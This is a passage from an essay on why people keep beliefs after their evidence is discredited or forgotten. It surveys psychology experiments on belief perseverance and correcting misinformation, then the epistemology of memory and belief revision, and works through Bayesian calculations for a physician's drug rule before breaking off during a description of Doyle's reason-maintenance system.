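The leading account of these results is that people explain what they have learned, then keep believing the explanation after the evidence is withdrawn. In the firefighter study, students who had read about the successful risk-taker often imagined him going into a fire to rescue people while a timid colleague stood by. Students who had read the opposite cases imagined a careful man weighing the dangers while a reckless one rushed in and put lives at risk. Neither story includes the two case studies, so each remains as convincing as before when the cases are discredited.

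Anderson and colleagues tested this account in a second experiment with 60 students. One group wrote an explanation before the debriefing, a second was debriefed without writing one, and a third did neither. The scores below use the same measure as before.

| Group | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a cautious success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
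| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

On this measure, 84% of the gap remained among students who had explained the relationship, compared with 45% among those who had not. Across all three measures Anderson and colleagues used, the figures ranged from 67% to 84% with an explanation and from 15% to 48% without one. Writing an explanation therefore made the belief considerably more persistent, but the belief could persist without it. Students who wrote nothing may still have thought of an explanation, which would account for some of the persistence in their group.

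The content of the explanations seemed to matter too. In the first experiment, students who had only restated what the two cases showed held on to their beliefs less than students who had offered a general reason. In the second experiment, the correlation was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Evidence from many more people fits the account. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 effects from experiments in which 6,878 participants received false information and then a correction. The false information shifted beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and the correction moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33. People who had received both still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from people who had received neither. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would believe the falsehood more than a randomly chosen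 person from the second 70% to 77% of the time. The falsehood persisted more strongly, and the correction had less effect, when people had generated reasons to believe the falsehood. Because that comparison is between studies that may differ in other ways, the firefighter experiment, which randomly assigned people to write an explanation or not, is still better evidence that explaining causes persistence.

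Keeping a belief because one can explain it can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that even worthless data can lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism, or to recall good evidence that they had overlooked. Suppose that when the physician read her trial, she reasoned that ageing kidneys clear drug D slowly. Learning of the dosing error removes the trial's factor of 8 from her odds, but it doesn't change what she knows about kidneys.

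How strongly the kidney explanation supports her belief depends on how easily she could have found one if the drug were harmless. If she could think of a plausible mechanism for 90% of harmful drugs and 80% of harmless ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and should barely change her belief. In the firefighter experiments, students adopted and kept either of two opposite theories with equal ease and found their explanations equally persuasive, even though at least one theory was wrong. This suggests that ratios near 1 are common.

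### The continued influence effect

Related research studies single facts in a story. In a much-copied experiment from the 1980s, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had people read about a warehouse fire in a series of short messages. The readers first learned that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, then read a correction saying the closet was empty. When they were later asked questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the thick smoke, many still mentioned the paint. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for this tendency of people to rely less on false information after a correction but not stop relying on it.

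The usual explanation closely resembles Anderson's. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes the idea that people build a simple mental model of the causes and effects in an event. Removing the paint from that model leaves the smoke unexplained, and people often prefer a complete account that contains an error to a correct but incomplete one.

Estimates of the effect's average size disagree sharply. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05 between exposure to the misinformation and how fully people's beliefs recovered. The correlation just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and is equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, a small fraction of the figure in *Debunking*. The two reviews drew on different collections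 of studies, and an average from either predicts poorly what any particular correction will do.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well when people had heard the false claim from a credible source, had heard it several times, or had believed it for some time before the correction. The physician got her rule from a published trial and a senior teacher, and has relied on it for ten years. If these findings extend to a case like hers, she would receive a correction under nearly the worst conditions for it to work.

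### How well do corrections of scientific claims work?

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk false claims about scientific subjects, such as vaccines and climate change. After corrections to the data, it covers 75 studies and 245 effects. They concluded that the attempts were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26).

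Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected to how Chan and Albarracín had calculated their average. Suppose people's belief in a false claim rises from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale when they hear it, then falls to 40 when they hear the correction. The correction removed 20 points of false belief, and 20 points persisted. Chan and Albarracín had entered the reduction as a positive number and the persistence as a negative one, then averaged them. In this example the average is zero, although the correction removed half of the increase. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 persisted. He warned against citing even these figures, because the studies are too different for an average to mean much.

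Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis. By their count, 35% of the papers they examined cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in their reply to Butler and colleagues, say that they never meant this. They use "debunk" to mean eliminating a misconception, not merely weakening it, and a score of zero means that as much of the false belief persisted as the correction removed. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and found the misreading in only six of the 52 citing papers. They also had practical reasons for combining the results. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both outcomes, and there were signs that researchers who study correction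 don't publish failed corrections, while those who study persistence don't publish cases where little persisted.

Butler and colleagues are right about the headline, because most readers would take "not successful" to mean that corrections do nothing, while on Chan and Albarracín's own definition the result means that corrections achieve about half of what they are meant to. But the reply's point about unpublished studies is good. If both literatures omit their weaker results, the separate figures for correction and for persistence are probably both too high. Neither side disputes that corrections help but usually fall short. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, takes the same position.

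### Forgetting the correction, or setting it aside

Psychologists disagree about why corrections don't fully work. One possibility is that people fail to recall the correction when they need it, so the false claim seems true simply because it is familiar.

A study by Swire and colleagues, summarised in *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* (Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim, 2022), supports this explanation. Participants rated their belief in a series of claims, learned which were true and which false, and rated them again either at once or after a delay. Belief in the false claims fell after the corrections, then partly returned over longer delays, though it stayed below its original level. Three experiments in *You don't have to tell a story!* likewise found that corrections generally worked better in immediate tests than in delayed ones. It made no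 difference whether the correction took the form of a story.

In Kemp and colleagues' first experiment, 48 students read headlines, some of them false, such as one reporting that President Obama took fewer vacation days than any other recent president. They later read the accurate version, which named President Clinton, and tried to say whether it corrected an earlier headline and what that headline had been. Finally, they tried to recall the true details. Recalling the false headline while reading the correction was associated with better memory for the truth if the student later remembered that there had been a correction, and with worse memory if they did not. Recalling an error while learning that it is false can therefore strengthen the error if the person later forgets that it was corrected. The sleeper effect works in much the same way.

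The rival explanation is that people remember the correction but use the false information anyway. *To be continued* tested the two explanations in six experiments with 1,446 participants. People frequently relied on information they recognised as misleading, and those who did this relied on misleading information more overall. They said they used it because it seemed relevant and explained things. After a debriefing, reliance fell most among the people who had identified the information as misleading.

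Some of this may not be belief. When a questionnaire asks what caused the smoke, people who have read of no other cause may name the paint because it is the best explanation they have. The sharp fall after debriefing fits this interpretation, since people would be unlikely to give up a real belief so easily.

The two explanations probably apply over different periods. Forgetting cannot account for the firefighter results, because the students answered soon after the debriefing and could still describe it. But people who reject a false claim can start to believe it again later, without meaning to, as they forget the correction. A physician who fully accepted a retraction could return to her old rule in the same way.

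### Retractions that worked

In some experiments people give up a false belief almost completely. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people who had each seen two of four invented news stories about COVID-19, such as reports that coffee or chilli peppers protect against the disease, and had then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, false beliefs and false memories of the stories had declined. The stories had at first also slightly changed what people planned to do. For instance, one about privacy cut intentions to download a contact-tracing app by about 5%. These effects had disappeared by the follow-up.

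The participants were also less inclined than before to believe false stories that were new to them. They may have become better judges of news, or only learned to distrust this questionnaire. Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting. Most of the 4,228 people who completed the original study also did not come back. Still, the false beliefs had not returned after a week, which is long enough for a correction to start fading.

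Impressions of other people also sometimes recover fully after a retraction. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a fictitious man, including a statement that he had kicked his dog hard in the head. When the experimenters retracted the statement, participants disregarded it entirely in two of the three experiments. An earlier study found no lasting influence in any of its four experiments, although its measure of impressions might have missed an effect.

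Invented childhood memories are a harder test. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Oeberst and colleagues interviewed people three times about events that had never happened to them, such as getting lost. Parents had helped to make the stories plausible. With strongly suggestive interviewing, 56% reported a false memory. After the researchers explained that people can build memories out of photographs and family stories, that figure fell to 23%, but about 60% still accepted that the event had taken place. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it. A few of them may have been right, because most children get lost at some point and their parents may have forgotten.

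Many of these people had lost the supposed memory but kept the belief. The opposite happened to the psychologist Jean Piaget. He had a vivid memory of his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when Piaget was a small child. He learned as an adult that she had made the story up, and he stopped believing it, but he could still picture the attack. He could correct his belief because he knew exactly which memory her confession concerned.

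### From laboratory beliefs to old principles

Nearly all of this research concerns beliefs that the experimenters had planted, usually minutes and at most weeks before testing them. The Stanford students had no stake in how firefighters behave and had never acted on their theory. A principle that someone has followed for decades could therefore be either easier or harder to dislodge.

Several findings suggest that an old principle would be harder to correct than a belief planted in an experiment. Repetition and delay both weaken corrections, and an old principle has been repeated many times over many years. The person who holds it has also had those years to think of reasons for it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of the field, cites research suggesting that debunking may be 60% less effective against misinformation already in circulation than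 against misinformation invented for an experiment. However, the American Psychological Association's statement reports that fact-checks of real claims worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

Old principles also tend to have more than one source of support, and a person who loses one of several good reasons for a belief should keep much of it. The firefighter experiments discredited everything the students had read, so the belief that remained was clearly a mistake. If a doctor still believes in a rule after a study supporting it is retracted, an observer would have to know her other reasons before calling it perseverance.

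The experiments also made revising a belief easier in one respect than it is in ordinary life, because the debriefing identified both the belief and the evidence for it while the students still remembered them. A retraction notice doesn't give that help to a physician who has forgotten the trial behind her belief.

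## Is it reasonable to keep a belief when its reasons are forgotten?

The students in the firefighter experiments were wrong to keep their beliefs after learning that their evidence was made up, but someone who has merely forgotten her evidence has learned nothing against it. Philosophers mostly agree that she may keep the belief if the evidence was good. They disagree about why, and about whether she may also keep it if the evidence was bad.

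### Goldman's pair of cases

Much of the debate concerns a pair of cases that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1999. In the first, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. A year later she still believes it but can't remember where she learned it. She assumes that she learned most of what she remembers in a proper way. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, meaning roughly that it is reasonable for someone who wants to believe what is true. The second case differs only in that Sally read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Goldman thinks her belief is not justified in this case.

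Sally's present state of mind is the same in both versions. If Goldman is right about both, a belief's justification can depend on events the believer no longer remembers. That contradicts time-slice theories, according to which only the person's present situation matters. A time-slice theorist could say that Sally's feeling of remembering justifies her belief, but then it would also justify her belief when her source was a tabloid, because she has the same feeling in that case. The theorist could instead look for support that Sally has only when her source was good. But people have forgotten the evidence for most of what they know, so most ordinary knowledge would be unjustified unless that support is very common.

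Suppose the physician has a colleague who is also 94% sure that drug D harms older patients. The colleague got the idea from a rival manufacturer's leaflet. She knew at the time that the leaflet was worthless as evidence, but she believed it because she disliked the salesman for D. Both women have now forgotten how they learned the rule, and both feel they learned it properly.

### Carrying the old justification forward

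Preservationists agree with Goldman that a belief's past matters to whether it is justified now. According to Frise's *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (2017), they hold that if someone formed a justified belief and has kept it in memory, it is still prima facie justified, meaning justified unless she has some reason to doubt it. Many preservationists also hold that a belief formed without justification remains unjustified. Together, these two claims lead to Goldman's verdict on both versions of Sally.

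Tyler Burge defends preservationism by considering long chains of reasoning. A mathematician proves a lemma on the first page and relies on it thirty pages later, when she no longer has its proof in mind. If the lemma lost its justification as soon as she stopped thinking about the proof, she would have to prove it again, and no long proof could justify its conclusion. Thomas Kelly adds a case in which two people finish the same long piece of reasoning in the same state of mind, but one made a serious error along the way. Plausibly, only the one who reasoned correctly is justified in believing the conclusion.

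McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, objects to the claim that a belief formed irrationally stays irrational. Suppose a father falsely believes that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so, and he had good reason to doubt the boy. Years later he has forgotten where he heard it. If the belief is still irrational, he ought to drop it. But nothing he can now think of counts against it any more than against his true belief that there were three Punic Wars. If by luck he dropped only the false belief, he could not explain why he had treated the two differently.

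A preservationist may answer that the father is blameless but not rational. McGrath replies that the father's blamelessness would still need explaining, and that his history can't explain it. McGrath also points out that Burge is more lenient about testimony, allowing that a listener can be entitled to believe a speaker who has no good grounds for what she says. It isn't obvious why people should have to meet a stricter standard when they rely on their own earlier selves.

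Frise attacks the more modest claim, that a belief keeps the justification it started with. He compares three people who learned the same fact equally well and are now asked about it. One recalls it vividly, another recalls it dimly, and the third draws a blank. Dim recall seems to justify less confidence than vivid recall. But a momentary blank is no evidence that the fact is false, so on preservationism the third person seems to keep all his original justification. He would then be better placed than the person who recalls the fact dimly, which is absurd. A preservationist could reply that drawing a blank weakens a belief's justification. Frise thinks the best explanation for this would be that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall the fact. But some of preservationism's rivals hold that this disposition justifies the belief by itself, without any appeal to the past.

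### How dependable is memory?

Goldman's own theory, process reliabilism, explains why the past would matter. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced or sustained it. Memory works on beliefs that a person already has, so it counts as reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs when the beliefs it receives are true. A remembered belief is justified if it was justified when it entered memory and memory is reliable in this way. The same sort of memory kept the physician's belief and her colleague's, but only hers is justified, because only hers was justified to begin with.

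The theory fits some of the psychology well. The woman who read the sponsored article about a food additive came to believe its claim only because she forgot who had paid for the article. She had no justified belief for her memory to preserve, so reliabilists needn't count her later belief as justified.

But memory also reconstructs, which creates a problem for reliabilism. Frise's (2023) survey of the field, *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, describes an argument he made two years earlier. Someone might form a belief for no good reason and keep it. Later her memory, which is generally reliable, might independently piece together the same claim, so that she would now believe it even if she had never held it before. By the reliabilist's standard, the belief is now justified despite its bad start. If so, reliabilism does not always imply, as Goldman concluded, that a belief like the tabloid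 reader's remains unjustified.

### Looking for present evidence

Another of Frise's cases favours theories that base justification on a person's present mental state. Smith still believes something he learned a few weeks ago but has forgotten the evidence for it. At noon today an exact mental duplicate of Smith comes into existence, with memories of a life he never had. The duplicate seems just as reasonable as Smith in holding the same belief, yet he has no past from which to inherit any justification.

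Evidentialists say that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has now. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman suggest that seeming to remember something is evidence for it, much as seeing a red wall is evidence that the wall is red. McGrath answers that most remembered beliefs come with no special experience, and that people use them in reasoning without any sense of recollecting. Conee and Feldman have also suggested that being disposed to recall something is enough to justify believing it. But someone may have completely forgotten a childhood phone number and still recognise it when a friend reads it out. Before the friend speaks, the person is disposed to recall the number but, McGrath thinks, has no justification for believing that it was theirs.

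Kevin McCain's version avoids that problem by treating the retained belief as the evidence. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that frogs have three livers but has forgotten that a biologist told him so. If he generally forms beliefs about animal anatomy on good evidence, then having this belief is a sign that he once had good evidence for it.

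The physician can calculate how strongly her holding the rule supports it. Suppose she would end up with a rule like hers for 60% of the drugs that harm older patients and for 10% of those that don't. Holding the rule then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Starting from even odds, that supports a credence of 6/7, or about 86%. This is less than her present 94% because the rule's existence is weaker evidence than the trial and the teacher's report were. If her colleague trusts leaflets and picks up such rules equally often for harmful and harmless drugs, the colleague's ratio is 1, and holding the rule is no evidence that the drug is harmful.

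The calculation suggests that in real life, people like the two Sallys will seldom have the same evidence now. Someone who once relied on a tabloid probably still reads tabloids, and is less likely to have come across better evidence since. That helps the evidentialist with most real cases but not with Goldman's, since he stipulates that Sally thinks equally well of her sources in both versions. An evidentialist who lets her rely on that opinion of her sources must say that both beliefs are justified.

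Dogramaci argues in *Forget and Forgive* that the appeal to a good track record is also circular, because nobody can support the belief that her memory has mostly been right without relying on memory. This is a serious objection if the question is whether to trust memory at all. It matters less to a physician deciding whether to trust one of her rules about drugs, since she can look up twenty of the others and count how many were correct.

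### Letting the belief count for something

McGrath concludes that it is a mistake to look for evidence that justifies keeping a belief whose reasons are forgotten. He defends epistemic conservatism, the view that it is rational to keep a belief unless one has a special reason to give it up. On this view, a person needs evidence to form a belief but not to keep it. Gilbert Harman had earlier defended a similar view, arguing that keeping track of the evidence for everything one believes would clutter the mind.

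The obvious worry about conservatism is that beliefs could then justify themselves. After a run of reds at roulette, a gambler decides that black is due. He had no good reason to believe this beforehand, but under conservatism he seems to have one now that he believes it. McGrath replies that the gambler still remembers his reasoning, and that a little ordinary thought would show him it was bad. A reason to give up the belief counts against him if he could easily construct it from what he has in mind, even if he hasn't done so. A reason that is very hard to find does not count in this way. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that led to a contradiction, but finding the contradiction took Bertrand Russell's brilliance, so Frege was not irrational before Russell told him.

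Treating a belief as evidence for itself also risks counting the same evidence twice. If the physician remembered the trial and her teacher's report, her odds would be 16 to 1. Multiplying by 6 because she also believes the rule would raise them to 96 to 1, or about 99%, although her belief came entirely from the trial and the teacher. One of McGrath's solutions is to count holding a belief in its favour only when the person lacks information about her past evidence.

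David Christensen objects that conservatism makes people unfairly partial to their own opinions. He imagines a device that finds a point about fish on which its owner disagrees with an expert and replaces the owner's belief with the expert's. The owner should surely use it, which suggests to Christensen that the owner's present opinions have no special standing. McGrath compares using the device to asking the expert a question. Someone can reasonably believe that scrod is a species of fish and also have good reason to ask an expert. Wanting to learn more doesn't make it irrational to hold the belief in the meantime.

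With these limits, conservatism applies mainly to old beliefs whose origins people have forgotten. It is also much weaker than its name suggests, because a good reason to doubt how one acquired a belief overrides it. But Frise's newly created duplicate is still a difficulty for conservatism. He has no earlier beliefs to keep when he is created but does a moment later, so conservatism seems to imply that he gains justification even though nothing in his mind has changed.

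### Does the past matter at all?

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend the general position behind evidentialism's focus on the present. Hedden holds that being rational means believing sensibly given one's present perspective. Moss calls the approach time-slice epistemology. Part of its appeal is practical, since a person deciding what to believe can use only what she has now. If she has forgotten her old opinion, a rule to start from it can't help her. If she remembers it, it is unclear why it should count for more than the opinions of equally competent people.

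Schwarz argues that this misunderstands rules about changing one's mind, which govern how an earlier state of mind should turn into a later one. Such a rule can require a belief to persist without requiring the person to later look up the earlier belief and decide whether to adopt it.

His main argument uses a far-fetched case in which a woman knows that a machine is about to make an exact copy of her in an exact copy of her kitchen. Afterwards, both women seem to remember going to school, though only the original ever went. If her beliefs have to fit only her present evidence, and she can't tell from it which woman she is, she should now be 50% confident that she is the original, and therefore that she went to school. Yet she has learned nothing she didn't expect beforehand, when she was rightly sure that she had been to school.

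Schwarz shows that this change would also cost her money. Before the copying, she would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school. Afterwards, when she is only 50% confident that she did, she would sell it for $0.60. She would be certain to lose $0.30, and could have predicted it. He concludes that she should stay confident.

The case has to be strange because in ordinary forgetting the retained belief can serve as evidence, but here it can't, since the copy holds it too. Schwarz accepts that evidentialism may work well enough in everyday situations. His conclusion also protects only beliefs that were rational to begin with. The same bet would cost the physician's colleague money if she planned to fall back to 50% on forgetting her leaflet. Her mistake was being 94% confident in the first place, but the loss would show only that her confidence before forgetting was inconsistent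 with her planned confidence afterward.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, also rejects the idea that a person's evidence depends only on her present state. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he remembers neither the event nor learning of it. On his view, he can reason directly from a fact he has retained, without having to infer what happened from how things seem to him today.

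### The laundering objection

Evidentialists and conservatives who approve of the colleague's belief seem to imply that a belief she had no right to hold became reasonable merely because she forgot its origins. Thomas Senor argues that if people lose no justification by forgetting good evidence, they should gain none by forgetting that their evidence was bad. Alexander Jackson makes the same point with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

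McGrath describes a man who has seen his brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman several times, jumps to the conclusion that his brother-in-law is cheating, and then takes a pill that erases his memories of the sightings. Conservatism implies that his belief gains support when he takes the pill. McGrath admits that this is counterintuitive, but notes that conservatism doesn't imply that the man is more rational than he would have been with the memories, and that the man has lost other things worth having, such as a reliable basis for his belief.

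Dogramaci defends forgiveness with a different example. Joe, a coffee addict, once persuaded himself by wishful thinking that coffee is healthy, and he has completely forgotten doing so. If his belief is still irrational, he is stuck with it, because he has no evidence against it and no reason to suspect how he formed it. New evidence would not fully correct his belief either, because he would combine it with his old confidence. The physician's colleague has the same problem. Her leaflet was worthless, so she should have stayed at even odds. A sound study with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 would then have lowered her confidence to 20%. Because she starts from odds of 16 to 1, the study lowers it only to 80%.

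Dogramaci notes that philosophers on both sides mostly just report a strong intuition about such cases. He tries to settle the matter by asking why people call each other irrational. He answers that criticism pushes people to form beliefs more carefully, which makes it safer for others to rely on what they say. But calling Joe's belief irrational won't discourage him from wishful thinking, because he can't trace the belief to it. If someone tells him how he formed the belief, that gives him a reason to reconsider, and calling the belief irrational adds nothing. Criticising what Joe did at the time is also a better warning to others. Criticising the surviving belief therefore serves no purpose, and Dogramaci infers that the word "irrational" does not apply to it.

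Dogramaci considers the objection that people might pretend to have forgotten. In his example, Sneaky, unlike Joe, remembers her wishful thinking but hides it. The objection is that it might be safest to criticise everyone in Joe's position, just as strict liability laws punish people for harms they could not have foreseen. Dogramaci replies that people can criticise both Joe and Sneaky if they can't tell them apart, but should criticise only Sneaky if they can. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because in real life people usually can't tell whether someone has really forgotten.

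Dogramaci's argument has two other weak points. First, criticising confident beliefs that nobody can trace might encourage people to record their reasons, as Leibniz recommended. Dogramaci says that people don't use such criticism to target forgetting, but perhaps they should when the belief affects other people's health. Second, a description can be accurate even when giving it does no good, just as a cliff is dangerous even if nobody will ever go near it.

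Still, he forgives less than his title suggests. He agrees that Joe doesn't *know* that coffee is healthy, that Joe's belief is unreliable, and that it is right to warn others not to take Joe's word for it. For a patient deciding whether to trust the colleague's advice about drug D, whether the colleague is irrational matters much less than how reliable the advice is.

### What the physician should do

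If no new evidence has arrived, the theories have these consequences for the two women:

| View | The physician, who read a sound trial | Her colleague, who read a worthless leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Preservationism, with both claims | Keep the rule | Give it up |
| Reliabilism | Keep the rule, if her memory is dependable | Give it up |
| Evidentialism | Keep the rule, as firmly as her present evidence supports | The same, if her present evidence is the same |
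| Conservatism | Keep the rule unless she has a reason to stop | The same |

Any other time-slice theory must also treat the two women alike if their present states of mind are the same.

All four views therefore allow the physician to keep her rule, but they differ on how confident she should be. Some preservationists would keep her confidence at 94%. Others, such as Michael Huemer, think that justification fades with time because memory has had more chances to go wrong. The evidentialist calculation above implies that she should drop to 86%. McGrath's conservatism lets her keep the belief but doesn't specify a level of confidence. This difference in confidence could affect what she prescribes if D is also the best treatment for a dangerous illness.

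According to preservationism and reliabilism, her colleague should give up the rule, but she can't act on that advice because she doesn't know it applies to her. Neither woman can remember whether she read the trial or the leaflet.

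## Why does bad news about the old evidence fail to reach the belief?

All four views let the physician keep her rule if nothing new turns up. Suppose a new, independent trial finds that older patients do well on drug D, with a likelihood ratio of 1/8. Her odds on the rule fall from 16:1 to 2:1, or from 94% to 67%, whether or not she remembers her original grounds.

If a journal instead announces that somebody fabricated her old trial, she should end up at 2 to 1, as she should after news of the dosing error. But if she has forgotten the trial, she stays at 16 to 1.

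The new trial is about drug D, so anyone with an opinion on D can see that it matters. Undercutting evidence is about a source, and it may not mention D. It might be an announcement that a statistician invented the data in forty papers. To see which of her several hundred rules this affects, a physician would have to know which ones came from those papers, and she has forgotten.

### Partial corrections and double counting

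She can still partly correct her credence if she suspects a connection. Suppose the announcement names a trial of D in older patients, and she thinks it 50% likely that this trial was among her grounds. Her credence should be 67% if it was and 94% if it wasn't, so she should adopt the average, about 80%. In general, her credence should fall by 27 percentage points times the probability that she relied on the trial. If that probability is only 10%, her credence should fall to about 91%.

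A credence of 80% is too high if she did rely on the trial and too low if she didn't, but over many corrections the two errors should balance out. The method also requires her to know how much the trial had contributed to her belief. She could estimate this by reading the retracted paper and judging how much it would have persuaded her, though it may have persuaded her more when she was younger.

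Forgetting can also raise her confidence. If she comes across the old trial again and takes it for a new one, her odds rise to 128 to 1, or about 99%. If she thinks the trial is equally likely to be old or new, she should average 94% and 99%, which gives about 97%.

Double counting also makes a later retraction harder to handle. Suppose she has counted the trial twice and then learns that it was fabricated. She remembers only the recent reading, so she divides her odds by 8 and returns to 16 to 1, where she was before she came across the trial again. She should have divided by 64 and gone down to 2 to 1.

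### Harman's two rules

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that keeping track of evidence would clutter the mind, discussed what people should do when the grounds for a belief are discredited in his book *Change in View* (1986). His example is Karen, who takes an aptitude test and is told that she has a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. She has done well in history and badly in music, so she decides that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Some days later she hears that the scores belonged to someone else, and that nobody can find her own.

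It seems obvious that Karen should drop her new opinions about her talents and her courses. Harman compares two rules that could explain why. Under negative undermining, people should give up any belief that they don't associate with an adequate justification. Under positive undermining, they should give up a belief only when they believe that their reasons for it were bad. If Karen remembers that her conclusions came from the test, she should drop them under either rule. If she has forgotten where they came from, she should still drop them under negative undermining, even if the scores were really hers. Under positive undermining, she can keep them even after she hears about the mix-up, because she doesn't realise that it affects them.

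Negative undermining follows from foundations theories, according to which a person should hold a belief only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. According to coherence theories, a belief's origins don't matter, and she may keep it as long as it fits with her other beliefs. Karen's conclusions fit together well even without the test. For instance, an easy course would explain how someone with no talent for history got a good grade. Harman defends a coherence theory and adds positive undermining to it, so Karen has to give up her conclusions when she knows they came from the wrong scores.

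Neither rule gives the physician the right answer. If she follows negative undermining, she gives up her belief as soon as she forgets the trial and the teacher, although both were good evidence at the time. If she follows positive undermining, she stays 94% confident even after the journal's announcement. The rules also can't account for her 50% suspicion that the trial was among her grounds, because Harman treats belief as mostly all-or-nothing.

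Harman also used positive undermining to defend people who keep beliefs after experimenters have discredited the evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, his explanation is that people don't recall that the discredited evidence produced the belief. This explanation fits a physician ten years later much better than it fits the students in the firefighter experiments, who could still describe the debriefing. Johnson (1988), in *Gilbert Harman Change in View*, wondered whether someone like Karen might keep her belief for another reason, such as a suspicion that a fidgety experimenter was lying in the debriefing. That is possible in some experiments, but none of the firefighter students reported such a suspicion.

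### Is remembering reasons too hard to be required?

Harman's main argument against negative undermining is that people can't follow it. They can store and retrieve only so much, and should save room for what matters. To keep track of the grounds for everything they believe, they would have to remember an enormous number of past perceptions and the reasoning that led from them to their present beliefs. Since nobody does this, negative undermining would require people to abandon most of what they believe. Harman concludes that the coherence theory is right.

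In a review of the book, Feldman (1989) objected that Harman had left out the evidentialist's answer, that a good track record can justify a belief whose original grounds are lost. Feldman's example was his belief that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. He thought he would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no such record of success. This is a sensible middle position, but it doesn't help with retractions. A physician who trusts her rule because her rules are usually right can't tell which of them a particular retraction affects.

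Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, criticised Harman's inference that because one method is too hard, an easier one must be rational. He distinguished tasks that are hard in practice, which a bigger and faster computer could do, from tasks that are hard in principle, which even a computer the size of the universe could not do. Remembering reasons is hard for people, but only in practice. A programmer can easily make a computer record which beliefs support which others. When the computer deletes a belief, it uses the record to find the beliefs that one supported and deletes any that lack independent support.

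Measuring coherence is probably much harder. To follow the coherence theory, a person has to compare her present beliefs with those she would have after a change, and judge whether the gain in coherence is worth a change of that size. Harman doesn't define coherence exactly, so Millgram guesses what it involves. He pictures beliefs as points in a network, joined by links of support that each have some chance of failing. The support that one belief gives another through a single chain of links is easy to calculate. But two beliefs may be connected by many overlapping chains, and 30 links can hold or fail in more than a billion combinations. Computer scientists call this the network reliability problem, and they have no efficient way to solve it in general. If coherence is anything like this, Harman has replaced a method that is hard in practice with one that is hard even in principle.

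Harman might reply that people could estimate coherence roughly. Millgram answers that Harman didn't allow his opponents the same excuse. Harman took the difficulty of remembering every reason as an argument for a different theory, rather than for remembering as many reasons as one can. By the same standard, the difficulty of measuring coherence should count in favour of a theory based on whatever the rough method measures, an imaginary rival that Millgram calls "Shmoherence Theory".

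Even if coherence were easy to measure, Millgram thinks the argument would prove too much. He imagines John, who fails a mathematics exam because he has a mental block and can't think clearly when he is hungry. A detailed enough model of John's mind would show that he couldn't have solved the problems. If inability were always an excuse, his wrong answers would be rational, and so would anything else that anyone did. Anyone who argues this way therefore has to explain which inabilities count as excuses. Millgram notes that a teacher may excuse a high school student from a difficult problem but refuse to excuse him a few months later at college, although his abilities haven't changed. What counts as too hard depends partly on what other people have a right to expect. Patients might reasonably expect a physician to know why she withholds a drug, even if nobody expects a diner to know why he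 avoids a restaurant.

Millgram traces such arguments to computer science, where engineers have to decide what a machine has the resources to do. He thinks the question makes sense for someone designing hardware but is confused when one *is* the hardware.

### A system that keeps its reasons

In 1979 Jon Doyle published a computer program of this kind, which stored reasons along with beliefs, an approach he calls reason maintenance. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified description. The system contains nodes, each of which can stand for a belief. Every node is either "in", meaning currently believed, or "out". The system also contains reasons, each with a list of nodes that must be in, a list of nodes that must be out, and a conclusion. If both conditions hold, the conclusion has to be in.

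The physician's rule needs three nodes:

- *Fabricated*: somebody fabricated the trial.
- *Sound*: the trial was sound.
- *Harmful*: drug D harms older patients.

Two reasons connect *Fabricated*, *Sound* and *Harmful*. The first makes *Sound* in as long as *Fabricated* is out, which amounts to trusting a published trial unless there is a reason not to. The second makes *Harmful* in if *Sound* is in.

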